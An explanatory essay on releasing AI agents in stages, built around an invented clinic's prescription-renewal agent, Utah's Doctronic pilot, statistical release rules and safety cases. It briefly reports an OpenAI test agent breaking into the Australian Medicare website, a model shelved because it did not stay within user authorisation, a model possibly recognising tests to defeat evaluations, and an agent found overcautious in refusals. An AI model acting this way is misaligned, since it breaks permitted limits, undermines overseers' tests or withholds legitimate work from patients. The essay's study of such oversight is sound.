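An operator can widen an agent's role in stages, starting with offline tests and shadow running alongside staff, then moving to action with a person's approval, independent action on a small share of cases, and finally wider use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring reliability thresholds before an agent leaves the test environment, much as aviation requires certification before an aircraft enters service. The operator should write down the threshold for each stage before that stage begins.

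### Five stages

The invented clinic might plan the stages for its renewal agent like this:

| Stage | Evidence it yields | What opens the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on 3,000 past renewals | Gross failures, and behaviour when records are missing | No serious errors, and every planted missing letter held for staff | A serious error, or an action outside its permissions |
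| Shadow running for a year | Error rate on 50,000 current renewals | Fewer than 8 serious errors | 8 or more serious errors, or a new model version |
| Approval by a pharmacist for three months | Share of errors that pharmacists catch | A catch rate of at least 80%, and an upper bound within the limit for any work the agent will do alone | A falling catch rate |
| Independent action on 10% of ordinary renewals for three months | Whether completed actions work | No serious errors, other errors within their limits, and a successful rollback drill | One confirmed serious error |
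| Wider use | Long-run error counts | A fresh decision every year | An alarm from monitoring, or a new version |

The offline test can pass an agent that makes too many errors and reject one that meets the clinic's limit. An agent that makes 1 serious error per 1,000 renewals, like the clinic's early version, would pass 5% of the time, and an agent with half the error rate the clinic allows would fail 14% of the time. Offline testing can also cause harm if the test environment isn't sealed. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was an unreleased model in an internal test.

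In shadow running, the agent receives each new renewal and records what it would do, but the scaffold sends nothing. Staff do the work as before, without seeing the agent's decision. If staff and the agent disagree on 3% of renewals, a second pharmacist has 1,500 to judge in a year, or about 125 hours of work. Comparing their decisions misses errors that both make, so the pharmacist also has to recheck some renewals on which they agreed. Shadow running also can't test conversations. If an agent must ask patients about side effects, it has to talk to patients before anyone can judge its questions.

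The approval stage tests the pharmacists as much as the agent, because the clinic will rely on them to catch errors. Letting the agent act independently then tests things the two earlier stages could not, such as whether the pharmacy receives each renewal exactly once.

### The loss-ratio rule

How much evidence a release needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a rule from two costs. W is the cost of releasing an agent whose error rate is too high, and D is the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of waiting:

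P(rate too high) × W ≤ P(rate acceptable) × D

Dividing both sides by W and by P(rate acceptable) turns this into a condition on the odds:

odds that the rate is too high ≤ D ÷ W = 1 ÷ L

The loss ratio L is W ÷ D, where W is the loss from a wrong release and D is the loss from a needless delay. If L is 100, release is justified only if the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 100 or lower after the test. If those odds were even before the test, a clean result must cut them by a factor of at least 100.

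Suppose the rate that is too high is p and the acceptable rate is half of it. A clean test of n independent cases multiplies the odds by ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))^n. Setting this to 1/100 gives the number of cases:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)) ≈ 9.2 ÷ p

The test requires 915 clean cases at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. The last figure is about 22 months of the clinic's renewals. It is three times what the rule of three requires because the test has to distinguish two fairly similar rates. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of p, the last figure would fall to about 51,000.

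These numbers depend on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 9 to 1 that the rate is too high needs about 136,000 clean cases at the last of these rates. A vendor who starts at 1 to 100 needs no test, so the vendor shouldn't choose the odds.

The loss ratio also has to fit the error rate. At the clinic's limit of 1 in 10,000, the agent would make half as many serious errors as the staff do now, so releasing it could hardly be 100 times worse than delaying it. A ratio of 100 makes more sense for an agent that would do far more harm than the people it replaces.

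### A year of shadow running

The clinic's year of shadow running yields 50,000 cases. The table shows what the clinic could conclude from three possible results. The odds are that the true rate of serious errors is at the limit rather than at half the limit. They start even, and each serious error doubles them.

| Serious errors | Observed rate per 10,000 | 95% upper bound per 10,000 | Odds that the rate is at the limit |
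|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 to 12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 21 to 1 |

The clinic found no serious errors, which is enough to show that the agent is within its limit. Finding one serious error would still have shown this. But the odds have fallen only twelvefold, so a clinic that required a loss ratio of 100 would need another 42,000 clean renewals.

Even a good agent, with a true error rate of half the limit, would make three or more errors in 46% of such years. But the upper bound is above the limit, so the clinic can't yet let the agent do all the work alone. It also can't keep extending the test until the figures improve.

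If the agent makes eight errors, it should go back to its developers. The agent has to be proven suitable, and one at half the limit would make eight or more errors in only 0.4% of years. The result doesn't prove that the agent has broken the limit, since one exactly at the limit would make that many errors in 13% of years. Because staff made every actual decision, the clinic would have learned this without harming anyone.

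The approval stage could still go ahead with seven errors, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.6 per 10,000. At that rate, even if pharmacists caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors who edited AI drafts did, about 1.8 per 10,000 would reach patients, slightly fewer than now.

### The clinic's decision

Suppose three serious errors occur during the year, all among the 2,500 renewals of insulin and blood thinners. The clinic had decided before the year began to judge these drugs separately, so it didn't choose the grouping to fit the errors.

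The agent made no serious errors on the other 47,500 renewals, so the upper bound for those is 3 a year. It made three on the high-risk drugs, which gives an upper bound of 7.8 a year. During the approval stage, the clinic plants 14 serious errors among the high-risk renewals. The pharmacists catch all 14, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 80%. At most 1.6 of the 7.8 errors would then reach patients, and the total for all drugs is about 4.5 a year. That is within the limit of 5 and less than half of the staff's 10.

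The clinic therefore lets the agent renew ordinary drugs alone but still requires a pharmacist to approve renewals of high-risk ones. There are about ten of these each working day, few enough that the pharmacist can work out each renewal before looking at the agent's proposal. The agent starts with 10% of the ordinary renewals, or about 1,200 in three months, mainly to reveal a faulty connection to the pharmacy or an unexpected number of minor errors. If nothing goes wrong, the agent takes on the rest.

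This decision has two weak points. The total combines three estimates, each with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. And if staff make nearly all their serious errors on high-risk drugs, patients on ordinary drugs could be slightly worse off than today, even though the clinic as a whole harms fewer people. The clinic could avoid that by leaving ordinary drugs to staff, but it would lose most of the time the agent saves.

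### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required one for offshore oil platforms and other hazardous operations. The argument starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The clinic's main claim would be that this version of the agent, under these restrictions, will cause no more than 5 serious errors a year over the next 12 months.

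| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely errs on ordinary drugs | No serious errors in 47,500 shadow renewals | The graders missed some, or the same patients recur |
| Pharmacists catch most errors on high-risk drugs | 14 of 14 planted errors caught | Real errors are harder to spot |
| Next year's work resembles last year's | Records of the case mix and model version | A nursing home joins, or the vendor updates the model |
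| The clinic can stop the agent in time | Rollback drill and error counts | Too few staff remain to take over |

A critic should start with the last column. If each patient accounted for four of the renewals, and outcomes for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the upper bound for ordinary drugs would rise from 3 to 7.5 errors a year, and the argument would fail. The clinic has too few serious errors to measure that correlation, but can estimate it from minor ones. The decision is defensible only if the estimate is close to zero.

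Safety cases can also fail because the people preparing them set out to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that those who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. One remedy is to pay someone to argue against deploying the agent, and to publish that argument beside the case for release.

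Several pieces of evidence may also fail for the same reason. Kaur argues that if a model recognises tests and adopts one strategy for all of them, combining many tests cannot reveal more than that strategy allows. Ten clean results could then make a safety case barely stronger than one would. Shadow running helps because it uses real cases, though a model might still detect that its actions have no effect.

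### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is making a similar decision about a real agent. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive some rules while a company tests an AI product. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the label, compares the prescription with a national database, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It may not change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

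The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of doctor review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold on those measures for starting or ending a stage.

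These samples are small for measuring rare errors. If each patient had one renewal, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would show only that fewer than about 120 renewals per 10,000 contain one. Finding none in all 1,250 would lower that bound to 24 per 10,000, which is 24 times the invented clinic's limit. The earlier evidence in Doctronic's proposal came from a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals, and the company's founders co-wrote the study.

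Medical Economics (2026) describes the pilot as excluding higher-risk drugs and those that require regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the agreement's original list of about 190 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The list has no injectable drugs, and therefore no insulin.

Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This way of counting favors the system, because getting a second opinion only on disagreements can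 only raise the score. No second doctor checked the approved renewals for anything the first had missed. The reviewers also thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more, but that would change the agent the doctors tested.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot at once. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before that changed, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time.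 This is a good answer for the stage when a doctor approves every renewal, but officials didn't define consistent safety.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* discussed whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. For the invented clinic, that access may matter more than the agreement rate, because a missing hospital letter is the fault most likely to get past every other check.

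The pilot has since moved slowly. A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The state began an independent review of the results and set up a working group with the board. It also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the state's expanded programme.

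Three more pilots followed in October. One company, Nolla Health, may prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly for the next 400, and then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee those reviews. The other two companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. One of them, August AI, will also handle repeat prescriptions for stable adults, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Requiring written approval is better than using a patient count, because someone has to take responsibility for reducing oversight.

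### Two decisions by AI developers

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently and offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability. He gave no error rate and did not say how reliable the models would have to be for Anthropic to allow this use.

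The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that its suppliers must allow every lawful use. By this account, the two sides disagreed less about reliability than about who may decide when a model is reliable enough. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. These rulings concerned the government's powers and did not settle whether the models were reliable enough.

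On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. This is a sensible reason to hold back an agent, because limits on its actions offer little protection if it works around them. The next day, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so each company still decides whether to release its own models.

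### The cost of waiting

Delay can also harm people. In 2017, Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Part of the gain came from their assumption that the cars would improve faster once they were on the road.

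The main objection to early release is that a regulator has to know that the cars are 10% safer. RAND itself estimated that showing even a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. Early release might also put worse cars on the road, and a few notorious crashes could turn the public against better cars. For agents, faster improvement adds another problem, because each new version needs new evidence.

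The loss-ratio rule makes the disagreement easier to settle. Suppose the clinic's staff make 10 serious errors a year, and the agent would make either 5 or 50. If it would make 5, delaying it for a year causes 5 extra errors. If it would make 50, releasing it for a year causes 40 extra. The loss ratio is 40/5, or 8, so the clinic should release the agent only if the odds are at least 8 to 1 that it would make 5 errors rather than 50.

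The case for early release is much stronger when the operator can detect and reverse mistakes quickly. If the clinic found every serious error, its sequential test would identify the bad agent in about five weeks, after about 4 extra errors. The loss ratio would then be about 0.8, and release would still be the better choice at even odds. If the clinic found only half of the errors, the test would take ten weeks and the ratio would be about 1.5.

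Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Late renewals plausibly cause some harm, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment faces a higher risk of a stroke. But the company stands to gain from a high estimate, and the state said in its update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Patients also get much of the convenience when a doctor still approves each renewal. Keeping that approval takes up the doctor's time and any delay it causes falls on the patient, but these losses are far smaller than those from having no agent at all.

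### Liability

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system bears the same responsibility, because American courts have seen few such claims. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

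Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, patients keep every legal remedy against the company, which must also cover any claims against the state offices that approved the pilot. The state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system issued. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it leaves one fewer person with a professional reason to object. If the company's insurance is too small or a patient can't prove what went wrong, the patient may bear the loss.

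In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not negligent. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

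A contract should specify who pays when an agent errs within its permissions, when it exceeds them, and when the vendor changes the model without notice. The vendor should pay for losses caused by unannounced changes, because only the vendor can prevent them. Liability also affects the release decision, because an operator that bears all the losses from serious errors will use a higher loss ratio than one that can pass them on to patients.

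### Who should decide

In the clinic, a senior pharmacist or doctor who answers for patients' safety should decide whether to deploy the agent, and should be able to stop it later without asking permission. The vendor knows the most about the model but gains from its release, and the manager gains from the money it saves. Before the decision, someone with no stake in the project should check the evidence, mainly to judge whether the test could have revealed a serious problem. Kaur recommends this role for independent evaluators of AI models.

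Outsiders often lack the information they need to decide whether to deploy. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. An operator can ask for these figures before buying, and if the vendor won't provide them, the operator has a reason to stay at the approval stage.

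A public body should have the final say on decisions that affect people who can't choose another provider. The American College of Physicians has urged Utah's licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. But the board's role is advisory, and a single state office approves the pilots, oversees them and reports on them to the legislature. To address this, Utah could publish a maximum rate of serious errors before Doctronic's next phase and require the board's agreement before doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.
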